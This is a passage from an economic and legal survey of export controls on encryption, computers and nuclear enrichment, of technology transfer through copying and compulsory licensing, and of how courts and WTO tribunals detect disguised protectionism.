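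The clearest commercial example came from an advisory committee to the Commerce Department. Brokat, a German company that had barely existed four years earlier, entered internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. By 1998 it had half of the European market, although encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue. American controls had helped a foreign start-up, much as Britain's ban had protected Belgian machine makers. The committee included industry representatives, though, and Brokat may have had other advantages.

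The damage to American software as a whole was less clear. In 1996 the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, found that American companies still dominated world markets. They also found that buyers who could not judge a product's strength sometimes chose a foreign one because it was labeled as stronger. James Lewis, a former US official, overstates the case against the controls in *H200* when he writes that foreign software companies were displacing American ones until the restrictions ended.

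The government loosened the rules several times. From late 1996, companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop *key recovery* within two years, a system in which a third party keeps a spare key that the authorities can obtain. This hurt sales, because foreign competitors and some governments told customers that all American products had a back door. In 1998 the government stopped requiring the promise for 56-bit products. In September 1999 it announced that companies could sell encryption of any key length to most private buyers after a technical review, and it issued the rules on 14 January 2000. Privacy groups, companies and members of Congress had pushed for the change, and in May 1999 a federal appeals court had ruled that the limits on publishing encryption source code violated the right to free speech.

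According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), the government still reviewed products before sale and could refuse to license strong encryption for foreign governments and militaries, the buyers most relevant to the security argument.

The old limits probably kept some foreign communications readable for several years, because most people use whatever encryption comes with their software and popular American products had weak default settings. Any proof of this is in classified records. Governments and criminal gangs that wanted to hide could choose from many foreign products, while ordinary users got the weak encryption. Some of the harm outlasted the rules. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could still trick many browsers and websites into using export-grade keys that their software had kept from the 1990s.

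### Computers

Fast computers help engineers design nuclear weapons, submarines and aircraft. In the 1980s only the United States and Japan made supercomputers in significant numbers, and in 1984 they agreed to coordinate sales to other countries. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) describes how simple the controls were when there were so few machines and sellers.

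Officials measured computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. In 1992 the Commerce Department required a license for any computer above 195 MTOPS. Typical new desktops in 2004 had 6,000 to 12,000, so each would have been a supercomputer 30 to 60 times over by the 1992 definition. From 1996 the limit depended on the destination. Western Europe and Japan faced almost none, while Iran, Iraq, Libya and a few others could buy practically nothing. China, Russia, India and about fifty other countries were in between. For civilian buyers in that middle group, the government raised the level above which a sale needed a license in five steps between 1996 and 2002:

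| Date | License-free limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in six years, while a chip that doubles in speed every 18 months improves only 16-fold in that time. Ordinary machines were also gaining processors, and the 2002 limit matched a popular 32-processor server.

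Buyers could also link many small computers into a cluster. The General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, reported in *Export Controls* (2000) that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. It called the control system ineffective. Officials at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory said that people in China and India knew how to build clusters, though running one was harder and took a lot of manual work. So the controls still caused some inconvenience.

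The law required the president to report on the military uses of any computers that a new limit would free from export controls. The August 2000 report covered 22 applications, but an earlier government-sponsored study had listed 172 that ran on machines up to 28,000 MTOPS. Of these, 47 ran on machines between the old limit and the new one. The report justified the new limit mainly with industry forecasts of what chipmakers would soon mass-produce. The forecasts may have been accurate, but they came from an industry that wanted to export more, which is a reason for caution. Officials updated the rule often, but they followed changes in the market more closely than changes in the danger.

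Enforcement also failed at times. Russia's nuclear weapons laboratory at Sarov illegally obtained 16 IBM computers, or 17 by GAO's count, and Russia moved them to a commercial computing center after two years of negotiation. A Sun Microsystems computer reached a Chinese military institute in 1997, and China returned it that November. Without any controls, the United States would have had less ground for demanding that the computers be moved or returned.

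By 2001 President Clinton favored ending the controls, but a 1997 law kept them in place, and the House voted 217 to 207 in 2003 against repealing it. The controls were no longer costing exporters many sales. In fiscal year 2005 the Department of Commerce approved 13 computer licenses for the middle group of countries, worth nearly $4.4 million, and denied none. In April 2006 the department replaced MTOPS with a new formula. Controls on AI chips, which a later section examines, also use performance thresholds.

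### Uranium enrichment and reprocessing

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent, and bombs typically use about 90 percent. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium to either level. Making a kilogram of 90 percent uranium takes about 193 *separative work units*, the standard measure of enrichment effort, if the waste keeps 0.3 percent uranium-235. About 128 of those units go into reaching 4 percent. A country that enriches uranium for reactor fuel has therefore already done about two-thirds of the enrichment work needed to turn that uranium into bomb material. The other sensitive technology, *reprocessing*, extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, which can also be used in bombs.

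After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed to show restraint in selling these technologies. The United States also pressed its allies to cancel deals. South Korea gave up a French reprocessing plant in 1976, and France withdrew from a similar contract with Pakistan in 1978. But West Germany went ahead with a 1975 deal to supply Brazil with reactors and fuel technology. The American company Westinghouse had wanted the reactor business, so Germans had some reason to suspect a commercial motive behind Washington's objections. But the security concern was real, since Brazil later ran a secret enrichment program.

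Canceling the plants probably mattered. South Korea never built a bomb. Pakistan did, but had to rely on enrichment, using centrifuge designs that the engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan had taken from the Netherlands. Its own plutonium production began only in the late 1990s. Matthew Kroenig, in *Importing the Bomb* (2009), found that countries that received sensitive nuclear help were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. The size of the effect is uncertain because suppliers may have helped countries that were already determined to build them. Scott Kemp, in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), argued that many countries could develop simple centrifuges without foreign help, so controls on supply offer less protection than governments assume.

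In February 2004, a week after Khan's black-market network was exposed, President George W. Bush proposed that suppliers refuse to sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to any country that did not already have a full-scale, working plant. NRDC's *The Bush Proposals to Curb Nuclear Proliferation* quotes his offer of "reliable access at reasonable cost" to reactor fuel for countries that renounced these technologies. Jackie Sanders, a US ambassador, argued that new plants had no economic justification, according to USINFO (2004), a government news service.

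The proposal would have closed a market to newcomers. Nearly all the world's commercial enrichment was then done by four suppliers: one each in Russia, France and the United States, and the British, German and Dutch group Urenco. Much of the benefit would have gone to foreign companies, so it is unlikely that Washington's main aim was to help its own. The Carnegie Endowment (2004), a think tank that supported the goal, warned that other countries would see "a new double standard". The nuclear nonproliferation treaty already divided countries by whether they were allowed to have weapons, and this rule would also have divided them by whether they could produce nuclear fuel.

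Boese reported in 2008, in *U.S. Joins Others Seeking Nuclear Export Criteria*, that the Suppliers Group never adopted the ban, which needed the agreement of all its members. The leaders of the G8 countries endorsed only a series of one-year pauses in new transfers. The United States then gave up the ban and supported criteria for buyers, such as membership in the treaty and acceptance of stronger inspections. It also proposed that suppliers sell only complete "black box" plants whose workings the buyer could not study. Canada and, reportedly, South Africa objected. Both had large uranium deposits and were considering selling enriched fuel instead of raw uranium. Argentina and Brazil opposed the inspection requirement. The objections served these countries' commercial interests, just as the ban would have served those of the established enrichers.

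In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted criteria for sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology. The criteria include black-box limits, which are meant to keep buyers from copying the technology, and let Argentina and Brazil meet the inspection requirement through their joint inspection agency. A newcomer that accepts the conditions can now be eligible, although each supplier still decides whether to sell.

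The offer of fuel took longer. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that inspects nuclear plants, opened a fuel bank in Kazakhstan in 2017 and received the first uranium in 2019. The bank can hold 90 tons of low-enriched uranium, about enough to fill one large reactor. A country can draw on it if political or other exceptional events cut off its normal supply. Donors, including the investor Warren Buffett, the United States, the European Union and several other governments, contributed about $150 million. Unlike Bush's offer, the bank does not require countries to give up enrichment. It weakens the argument that a country needs its own enrichment plant in case others stop selling, but it doesn't help a country that wants to make money from enrichment.

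### When controls slowed a weapons program

The nuclear controls had more effect than the encryption limits because the items were scarce and hard to copy. A reprocessing plant takes years to build and only a few countries could supply one, so a single government's refusal could stop a deal. Buying parts was also not enough. Libya bought centrifuge components from Khan's network but had not enriched any uranium when it abandoned its weapons program in December 2003. Lewis, a harsh critic of export controls, accepts that limits on the know-how for military jet engines worked. Encryption software cost almost nothing to copy, and its mathematics was in published papers. Computers went from scarce and hard to copy to easy to obtain in about a decade.

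The successful controls also placed a smaller burden on the countries that imposed them. France lost one contract when it refused to supply Pakistan with a plant. The broad Cold War lists put licensing rules on billions of dollars of ordinary trade with friendly countries, and the encryption limits weakened a security feature in products that millions of people used.

The countries that applied the successful controls mostly shared the fear behind them, so they did not need to agree on commercial questions. Bush's proposal would have fixed the list of nuclear fuel producers, and it needed the consent of governments that hoped to join that list. They refused, and the United States spent four years on a ban that never took effect, while stricter conditions on sales were not adopted until 2011. A rule that appears to protect established producers can harm security as well as trade when it depends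 on the cooperation of the countries it excludes.

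## Catching up by copying

Export controls work poorly on technology that is easy to copy, but such technology lets a country that is behind use ideas that others have paid to develop. In the 1950s, Alexander Gerschenkron, an economic historian at Harvard, built a theory of late industrialization on this. He argued that latecomers have an *advantage of backwardness* because they can install the newest equipment straight away, without paying for the failed experiments behind it. He observed that German blast furnaces soon became better than English ones, and that by the early twentieth century southern Russia, which had started even later, was building better-equipped furnaces than Germany's. He thought that the wider the gap, the faster a country could grow once it began to industrialize.

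Late starters struggled to begin industrializing because they were short of savings, experienced managers and disciplined factory workers. In Gerschenkron's account, large investment banks made up for some of these shortages in Germany, and the state did so in Russia. Most of the countries that were far behind in 1870 were still far behind in 1913, so the chance to borrow technology cannot have been enough by itself for them to catch up.

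### What books can carry

Knowledge is *codified* when someone has written it down, for instance in a manual or a patent, so that a reader can use it without meeting the author. *Practical knowledge*, which economists also call tacit, is the unwritten skill that infant industries have to learn on the job. A master spinner, for example, could not list every movement involved in running a machine. Codified knowledge is cheap to reproduce, but it is useful only to people who can read it and have enough practical knowledge to apply it.

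Ishikawa Masatatsu, who set up Japan's first cotton-spinning mill, had an English book on the subject but could not read it. There was no adequate English-Japanese dictionary, so a translator spent a year putting the book into Dutch, which Ishikawa knew. The mill opened in 1867, eleven years after a local lord hired him as an adviser.

Japanese also lacked words for much of what such books described. After American warships arrived in 1853, the government founded the Institute of Barbarian Books to produce dictionaries. Government translators coined technical terms from Chinese characters, which educated Japanese already knew. Their word for the telegraph, *denshin*, combines the characters for "electric" and "message". A small English-Japanese dictionary came out in 1862 and a much larger one in 1871. At least 74 percent of the people known to have translated technical books between 1870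 and 1885 were government employees. Private publishers had little reason to pay for translations, since a competitor could paraphrase a finished one and sell it.

Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, used library catalogs to count technical books in 33 languages. In 1870, 84 percent of the books were in English, French, German or Italian, and 71 books were in Arabic. Japan was then no better off than other countries outside Europe. But its national library held 706 technical books in Japanese from before 1880 and 2,823 from before 1890, which was more than any language except English and French had in 1870. Over about the same period, manufactured goods rose from about a quarter of Japan's exports until 1883 to about 60 percent from 1896.

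Other things changed in Japan in those years, so the three economists looked at which industries had the most to learn from the books. They compared the wording of 460 English technical manuals with summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852. Manuals on textile yarn were the most similar to the patents, and those on lead, spices and charcoal were among the least. Exports from a Japanese industry one standard deviation higher in similarity grew 12 percentage points a year faster between the early 1880s and about 1910. The pattern appeared only after about 1890, and it did not appear in poor countries without such books.

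The comparison with rich countries is less clear. Juhász and colleagues report that countries speaking the four main technical languages did better in patent-heavy industries than countries without books. But their estimates imply that in the rich countries these industries grew only about as fast as others, perhaps because the technology was no longer new there.

Japan also bought practical knowledge. One of its purchasing agents advised sending home an instructor, or "live machine", with each machine. The government hired 2,400 foreigners, who provided 9,506 person-years of work, and their pay took about 2 percent of its spending in 1876. Instructors and books probably helped the same industries, so the study cannot fully separate their effects. But the hiring had peaked by 1875, about a decade before manufactured exports took off. Japan also had many more readers by then, with about 91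 percent of boys and 72 percent of girls enrolled in elementary school by 1890.

### German patents in American hands

The United States was a latecomer in organic chemistry. Between 1900 and 1910, German firms received 70 percent of the American patents on synthetic organic compounds. In October 1917, Congress allowed American firms to use enemy-owned patents that would help the war effort. A week before the armistice in November 1918, it confiscated all of them. The official in charge, the Alien Property Custodian, justified this on national-security grounds, arguing that Germany could prepare for another war if it kept its foreign markets. The Chemical Foundation then licensed the patents to American firms at below-market rates.

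Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, used this episode to test whether access to foreign inventions discourages a country's own inventors or makes them more productive. They tracked American patents from 1875 to 1939 in 7,248 narrow fields of chemistry. American firms had taken at least one license in 336 of these fields. Tariffs and better universities helped every field, so a difference between the two groups should come from the licenses. In licensed fields, American inventors gained about 0.15 more patents a year than in the others, an increase of 20 to 25 percent. French inventors, who could not take licenses, showed no such increase.

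Firms probably chose licenses in fields they already cared about, which could exaggerate the effect. Moser and Voena checked for this by using the number of confiscated patents in each field, a number American firms did not choose, and found similar or larger effects.

The full effect took eight to nine years to appear. Patents are supposed to describe an invention well enough for others to use it, but often they did not. In a 1923 court case, Louis Freedman, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia, failed to make the gout drug cinchophen from confiscated German patents. BASF had left crucial details out of its patent on making ammonia, and American firms needed nearly a decade to reproduce the process. Du Pont's early batches of indigo, a blue dye, came out green. The company later invented more in the fields where it held licenses, and its licenses had about four times the effect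 of those held by other firms. That would make sense if much of the learning came from producing the chemicals.

Baten, Bianchi and Moser (2015), in *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?*, found that German patenting increased in fields where American firms had taken licenses, even though German firms had lost exclusive rights in a large market. They examined 79,591 German chemical patents from 1900 to 1930. After 1918, German inventors in the licensed fields applied for about three more patents a year than the trend in other fields would predict, a 28 percent increase over their earlier average of 10.8.

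Some of the new patents may have been defensive and of little value. German patent holders had to pay fees that rose every year to keep their patents, so Baten and colleagues also counted only patents that owners kept for at least five years, and still found a 17 percent increase. More firms entered the licensed fields, and the increase in patents was largest where there had been little competition before. The three economists think that the threat of competition pushed German firms to invent.

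This is good evidence that losing some exclusive rights doesn't always stop a leader from investing. But the German firms lost only their American patents in the confiscation, and they quickly returned to the American market. They could also treat the loss as a wartime accident. A company that expected to lose the rights to every future invention might behave differently.

### Bell Labs opens its patents

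In 1956 an antitrust settlement created a similar experiment within the United States. The Bell System ran most American telephone service, made its own equipment and owned Bell Labs, whose researchers had invented the transistor. The government had sued in 1949 to split off the manufacturing arm, but the Defense Department considered Bell vital to national defense and lobbied against a breakup. The settlement kept Bell whole but required it to license all its existing patents for free and stay out of every industry except telecommunications.

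The settlement opened 7,820 patents, or 1.3 percent of those in force in the United States. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured how much other inventors built on these patents by comparing how often later patents cited them with how often they cited similar patents that Bell did not own. Citations rose by 17 percent over the first five years. The increase was 32 percent among start-ups and individual inventors and about 6 percent among large, old companies. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, later called the antitrust suit one of the most important developments for the commercial chip industry.

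In telecommunications equipment, the market the government had been trying to open, Watzinger and colleagues found no increase. Bell's telephone companies bought their equipment from Bell's own factories and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. A newcomer could use the technology but had hardly anyone to sell to. This also bears on the German result, because access to patents alone may do little if the leading firm controls the customers.

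Bell built less on its own patents after 1956, although other inventors more than made up for the drop. This is some evidence that copying discourages the leader. The drop could easily have been larger at another company. Regulators set Bell's profits as a return on its investment, so it had less to lose from free licensing, and the settlement had already barred it from the industries where most of the new invention took place.

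### Copying as national policy

Some countries declined to recognize foreigners' patent rights. The Netherlands abolished its patent law in 1869, when many free traders regarded patents as monopolies, and did not bring patents back until 1912. Dutch firms made margarine, a French invention, from 1871, and Philips began making light bulbs of the kind Edison had developed in 1891. None of them needed a license at home. Switzerland had no lasting national patent law until 1888, and the law did not cover chemical processes until 1907, when Switzerland gave way to German threats of trade retaliation.

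Countries without patent laws still produced many important inventions, according to Petra Moser's studies of exhibits at nineteenth-century world's fairs, which Baten and colleagues cite. Patents seem to have affected what people invented more than whether they did. Inventors without patents favored products they could protect by secrecy, and food processing grew from about a tenth of Dutch exhibits to more than a third after the Netherlands abolished patents in 1869.

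The United States granted patents from 1790 but discriminated against foreigners. Under the law of 1836, an American paid $30 to apply, a British subject $500 and any other foreigner $300. American copyright did not cover foreign authors living abroad until 1891, so publishers reprinted British books freely. Charles Dickens's *A Christmas Carol* cost five shillings (about $1.20) in London and six cents in an American reprint. Readers benefited, but American authors complained that they could not compete with books publishers got for free. The law of 1891 protected foreigners only if printers set the type for their books in the United States, a condition that served American printers and had nothing to do with authors' rights.

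After catching up, these countries mostly switched from copying to protecting intellectual property. Philips opened a research laboratory in 1914, two years after the Netherlands restored patents, and came to hold many patents of its own. The United States was a leading advocate of the 1994 trade agreement known as TRIPS, which requires members of the World Trade Organization to protect patents and copyright, including those of foreigners. This resembles Chang's charge that rich countries kick away the ladder, but a country can also change its policy because its own inventors now have more to lose from copying. Japan was an exception because it adopted a patent law in 1885, while it was still far behind. An official sent to Washington in 1900 explained that Japan had looked for what made the United States great "and found that it was patents".

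### When blocking a copier raises output

Economists have long disagreed about how competition affects invention. Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that large firms with some market power invent more, because they can keep the returns. Kenneth Arrow replied in 1962 that a monopolist has less reason to invent, because profits from a new product partly replace those it already earns. Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2005) combined the two views, arguing that a new rival pushes the leader to invent to stay ahead when there is little competition, but only shrinks the reward for inventing when competition is already fierce. The German results fit the case where there is little competition.

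An invented example shows what the disagreement depends on. A company can develop a new dye that will cost $20 a ton to make and sell for ten years. At a price of *p* dollars a ton, buyers want 100 − *p* thousand tons a year. Alone in the market, the company earns most by charging $60, at which it sells 40,000 tons and makes $1.6 million a year. A copier needs four years to learn the process. Competition then pushes the price down to $20, sales double to 80,000 tons and the profit disappears.

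The company therefore earns $16 million over the ten years if the government blocks the copier and $6.4 million if it does not. Ignoring interest, the company will develop the dye only if it expects to earn back the development cost.

| Cost of developing the dye | Total output if copying is allowed | Total output if copying is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 640,000 tons | 400,000 tons |
| $10 million | none | 400,000 tons |
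| $20 million | none | none |

Blocking the copier raises output only when developing the dye costs between $6.4 million and $16 million. Below that range, blocking makes the dye scarcer and more expensive, and above it nobody makes the dye either way. A government that has to choose one rule for many products loses 240,000 tons by blocking copiers on each product below the range and gains 400,000 tons on each product within it. By this measure, blocking is worthwhile only if there are more than three products within the range for every five below it.

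The time the copier needs matters as much as the cost. If learning the process takes seven years, the company earns $11.2 million before the copier arrives, so it will spend $10 million on the dye even without protection. Blocking the copier would then cut output from 520,000 tons to 400,000. In the 1920s American chemical firms were that slow even with the German patents in hand, so the German firms' practical knowledge may have protected them better than the law did. A method that transfers practical skill quickly would weaken this protection, and a later section considers whether AI distillation does this.

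Once the dye exists, its development cost has been spent, and blocking the copier can only reduce how much dye is made. The case for blocking rests entirely on the effect on products that nobody has developed yet. In both the German and Bell episodes, the government opened up inventions that already existed, and firms had little reason to expect it to happen again. The episodes are therefore strong evidence that copying helps others invent, but weaker evidence about how leading firms behave when they expect copying from the start.

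The table also leaves out the copier's own inventions. If the copier finds a way to make the dye for $10 a ton and others adopt it, sales rise to 90,000 tons a year. The table covers the whole world's output, while governments mostly count their own country's. A small country, as the Netherlands was, can copy without much affecting the leader's decision, because the leader earns most of its profit elsewhere. A very large copier would affect that decision more.

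### Slowing a rival on purpose

A leader might want to hold a rival back even when copying poses no threat to invention. Economists usually think this would be self-defeating, since a country gains when foreigners get better at making the things it imports. *Sabotage as Industrial Policy* (Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman, 2024) examines when that view fails. It defines sabotage as any measure that lowers a foreign country's productivity, and its main example is the American restrictions on China's chip industry.

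In their basic model, two countries trade many goods, and buyers get each good from whichever country makes it more cheaply. If the leader makes its rival slightly worse at something it exports, the rival still sells it, only at a higher price, and the leader's consumers are poorer. If the leader does so much damage that the rival can no longer compete, production moves to the leader's own workers. Demand for their labor raises their wages relative to the rival's, so they can buy more of everything they still import. Against this, the leader now makes the sabotaged goods at a higher cost. To a close approximation, real income changes by

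s × [1 ÷ ((1 + θ)(1 − m)) − ln(c)]

where *s* is the share of spending that goes on the sabotaged goods, *m* is the share of all spending that goes on imports, *θ* measures how strongly trade responds to costs, and *c* is the leader's cost for the sabotaged goods divided by the rival's cost before the sabotage. Suppose *θ* is 4 and imports take a fifth of spending. The first term in the brackets is then 0.25, and the leader gains only on goods that it can make for no more than about 28 percent above the rival's cost. For goods that make up 1 percent of spending, a 10 percent cost gap gives the leader a gain of about 0.15 percent of its income, and a 50 percent gap gives it a loss of about the same size.

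A fuller version of the model allows for trade costs and for chips that are not perfect substitutes. Using American data, Liu and colleagues find that partly disrupting foreign chip production would lower American real income, while disrupting it completely would raise it. If trade responds strongly to costs, even a large disruption helps the United States less than a small improvement in foreign chipmaking would. The rival always loses in the model, which assumes that the rival cannot retaliate, that sabotage costs nothing, and that nobody learns from experience. Britain's machinery ban and the American encryption rules both helped foreign competitors grow, an effect that a model without learning cannot capture.

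The theory makes it harder to infer a government's motive from its policy. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. Liu and colleagues also quote him arguing that thorough export controls could impose costs on adversaries and weaken their armed forces. A government that cared only about income would want thorough controls too, so such controls do not show whether income or security came first. Leaky controls are somewhat better evidence of motive, because in this model they make the leading country poorer. A government that knowingly keeps them probably has a reason other than national income, such as security or the interests of particular companies. The model cannot show which companies would lobby for sabotage, because no company in the model earns a profit.

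## How courts and trade tribunals detect disguised protection

Judges, like economists, find it hard to infer a government's motive from its policy. Courts and trade tribunals have therefore developed ways to judge whether a safety rule is disguised protection without proving what its makers wanted. The tests in the next section borrow from these methods.

The legal scholar Alan Sykes (1999), in *Regulatory Protectionism and the Law of International Trade*, defined regulatory protectionism as a cost disadvantage that a regulation puts on foreign firms, either by discriminating against them or by burdening them in a way that its genuine aim does not require. Under this definition, a country is being protectionist if it requires a type of airbag that only its own factories make when cheaper foreign ones are just as safe. A strict limit on exhaust fumes is not protectionist, even if foreign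 carmakers pay more per car to meet it because they sell fewer cars, as long as no milder rule would clean the air as well. Sykes added that the protection "need not be deliberate", since regulators may overlook the effect on trade.

A later model shows how a government can end up with too strict a rule without wanting to help its own producers. Sykes (2017), in *Regulatory Consistency Requirements in International Trade*, assumed that the government gives the losses of foreign producers a weight λ, which is less than 1. It then tightens a standard until

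harm prevented by the next step = cost of the step at home + λ × cost of the step to foreign producers

Suppose tightening a safety rule would prevent $8 million of harm a year and cost $6 million at home and $4 million abroad. The world would lose $2 million, but a government that ignores foreigners would count a $2 million gain. It will tighten the rule unless it gives foreign losses at least half the weight of domestic ones. This problem arises only if the country buys enough that foreign sellers have to absorb some of the cost.

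Needless rules also waste more than tariffs do. A $2 tariff on 30 million imported units brings the treasury $60 million. A pointless rule that costs foreign producers $2 a unit can raise prices just as much, but the producers spend the $60 million on unnecessary tests or equipment. Sykes used this difference to help explain why world trade law tolerates some open protection but forbids protection through regulation.

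### Whether a milder rule would do

The US Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states. The Supreme Court infers from this that a state or city may not discriminate against outside goods unless it has a legitimate purpose that it cannot achieve as well in a less discriminatory way.

In *Dean Milk v. Madison* (1951), the Court considered a Madison, Wisconsin, health ordinance that let dealers sell milk as pasteurized only if it was processed at a plant within five miles of the city's central square. Dean Milk, an Illinois company, had plants 65 and 85 miles away, which Chicago's health officials inspected. The Court did not dispute that Madison wanted safe milk, but it struck down the rule because the city had other ways to ensure safety. Madison could have sent inspectors to the distant plants and charged the company for the inspections, or relied on federal ratings of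 other cities' inspections. The city's health commissioner had testified that the second approach would protect consumers adequately.

The ordinance also kept out milk from most of Wisconsin, but the Court thought this made no difference. A rule can shield local producers even when it also excludes some producers from the same state. Three justices dissented. Hugo Black argued that Dean Milk could have pasteurized its milk in Madison, and that the Court was replacing a good-faith health law with alternatives that might protect people less.

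In *Maine v. Taylor* (1986), by contrast, the Court upheld an openly discriminatory ban by eight votes to one. Maine had banned imports of live baitfish, and prosecutors charged Robert Taylor, a bait dealer, after he had 158,000 golden shiners delivered from outside the state. Scientists testified that imported baitfish carried parasites that were uncommon in Maine's wild fish, and that shipments could include other species that would harm native ones. Nobody had a workable way to inspect huge numbers of tiny live fish for either danger. The Court held that Maine did not have to rely on an inspection method that someone might develop later.

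There was some evidence of a protectionist motive. A statement opposing repeal of the ban included the question of why Mainers should spend their money in Arkansas when they could spend it at home. The Court gave this remark little weight against the scientific testimony. Justice John Paul Stevens, the lone dissenter, thought uncertainty about the danger and the alternatives should count against a state that discriminates. The burden of proof often decides such cases, because the government usually knows more than anyone else about what it considered and rejected.

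### The exceptions in Article XX

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which the World Trade Organization (WTO) took over in 1995, forbids most import bans and requires governments to treat imports no worse than similar domestic goods. Article XX allows exceptions on ten grounds, including for measures "necessary" to protect health. Its opening clause, quoted in the WTO's *Analytical Index of the GATT*, denies these exceptions to any measure applied as "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination" or "a disguised restriction on international trade".

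WTO judges decide whether a trade restriction is "necessary" much as the Supreme Court decided Madison's case, by asking whether a less restrictive rule would have worked. South Korea made small shops choose between selling domestic and imported beef, to stop them from passing off cheap foreign beef as Korean. Most stopped selling imported beef. The Appellate Body, the WTO's appeal tribunal, ruled that Korea could have caught cheats with targeted inspections, as it did for other foods, and had instead moved the cost of enforcement from its own budget to sellers of imported beef. In 2001, however, the Appellate Body upheld France's ban on asbestos, because the cancer risk was well established and rules for "controlled use" would not have removed it.

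The WTO's Appellate Body decided its first case, *United States* (1996), usually called US–Gasoline, on the opening clause. To stop gasoline from getting dirtier, American regulators compared it with gasoline from 1990. Most domestic refiners had to match their own 1990 quality, while importers usually had to meet a fixed standard based on the American average. Suppose that average was a pollution score of 100. A Texas refinery that scored 120 in 1990 could keep selling gasoline at 120, while a Venezuelan refinery with the same score had to get its gasoline down to 100. Foreign refineries that had been cleaner than average benefited from the fixed standard, but Venezuela and Brazil complained.

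The Appellate Body accepted that the rule served clean air, then examined the reasons for treating foreign and American refiners differently. The United States argued that officials could not reliably check foreign refineries' records, but it had not shown that it had seriously sought help from the Venezuelan and Brazilian governments. It also argued that American refiners would have found it physically and financially impossible to meet the average standard at once, but it had not considered the same difficulties for foreign refiners. The Appellate Body concluded that the discrimination "must have been foreseen, and was not merely inadvertent or unavoidable". In 1994, regulators had proposed letting some foreign refineries use their own records, but Congress denied the funding.

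### A sound ban with a bad exemption

Brazil banned imports of retreaded tires, which are worn tires with a new outer layer. Retreaded car tires wear out sooner than new ones and cannot be retreaded again, so importing them adds to waste. Mosquitoes that spread dengue breed in water that collects in piles of waste tires, and the piles give off toxic smoke when they burn. The European Communities, whose retreaders lost sales, proposed alternatives such as recycling, landfill and better enforcement of Brazil's existing waste rules.

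The Appellate Body's 2007 report, Brazil–Retreaded Tyres, upheld the ban on imported retreaded tires as necessary. Better enforcement would complement the ban but could not replace it, and the disposal methods had risks of their own or cost too much to handle many tires. But Brazil lost over its exemption for tires from MERCOSUR, a South American trade bloc, which it had granted after Uruguay won a case in the bloc's tribunal. According to the Europeans, imports under the exemption had risen from about 200 tons to 2,000 tons a year by 2004. A lower panel had excused them as too few to undermine the ban, but the Appellate Body looked mainly at the reason for the exemption. It found that complying with a trade tribunal's ruling was unrelated to the ban's aim of reducing the health risks from mosquitoes, and that each exempted tire worked against that aim. Brazil could also have raised a health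 defense in the MERCOSUR case but did not.

Brazilian retreaders had obtained court orders that let them import used tires as raw material, which the Appellate Body also found unjustifiable. According to the US Trade Representative's summary, *Measures Affecting Imports of Retreaded Tyres*, Brazil had until 17 December 2008 to comply. In 2009 it reported that it now refused import licenses for retreaded tires of any origin, a stricter ban that the ruling allowed.

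To reduce smoking by young people, a 2009 American law banned cigarettes with added flavors such as fruit, candy and clove, but it exempted menthol. Nearly all clove cigarettes on the American market came from Indonesia. Menthol cigarettes made up about 26 percent of the market and were mostly American. Indonesia complained under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which has no list of exceptions, so the judges had to consider the American justification when deciding whether the law treated imports worse.

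The US law at issue in US–Clove Cigarettes banned clove cigarettes but allowed menthol ones, without mentioning where either came from. In its 2012 report on the case, the WTO's Appellate Body said that judges must examine such a rule's "design, architecture, revealing structure, operation, and application". The banned cigarettes were mainly Indonesian and the permitted ones mainly American, although both had a flavor that hides the harshness of tobacco from beginners. The United States argued that banning menthol would send millions of smokers into withdrawal and create a black market. The Appellate Body answered that smokers are addicted to nicotine, which they could still get from ordinary cigarettes.

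The United States agreed to comply with the WTO ruling by 24 July 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Tobacco Control Act's Ban of Clove Cigarettes and the WTO* (2012). It kept both the ban and the menthol exemption, however, and settled with Indonesia in 2014. Clove cigarettes had only about 0.1 percent of the American market, so banning them protected menthol brands from very little competition. The exemption mostly spared American companies the cost of the rule. A later section examines a 2026 American exemption for domestic open models that raises a similar issue.

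Governments rarely win under Article XX. Rangel (2022), in *WTO General Exceptions*, counted two successes in 48 attempts to use it or its counterpart for services. Rangel works for Public Citizen, a consumer group critical of the WTO. The count is poor evidence that most health rules are protectionist, because a government needs the exception only when judges have found or may find that it broke another trade rule. The count also lists Brazil's case as a failure, although the judges endorsed its ban.

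### Scientific evidence and consistency

The WTO's Agreement on Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures also requires governments that restrict food, animals or plants for health reasons to base the restriction on scientific evidence and a risk assessment. They must not arbitrarily seek more protection against one risk than against a comparable one if the difference discriminates or disguises a restriction on trade.

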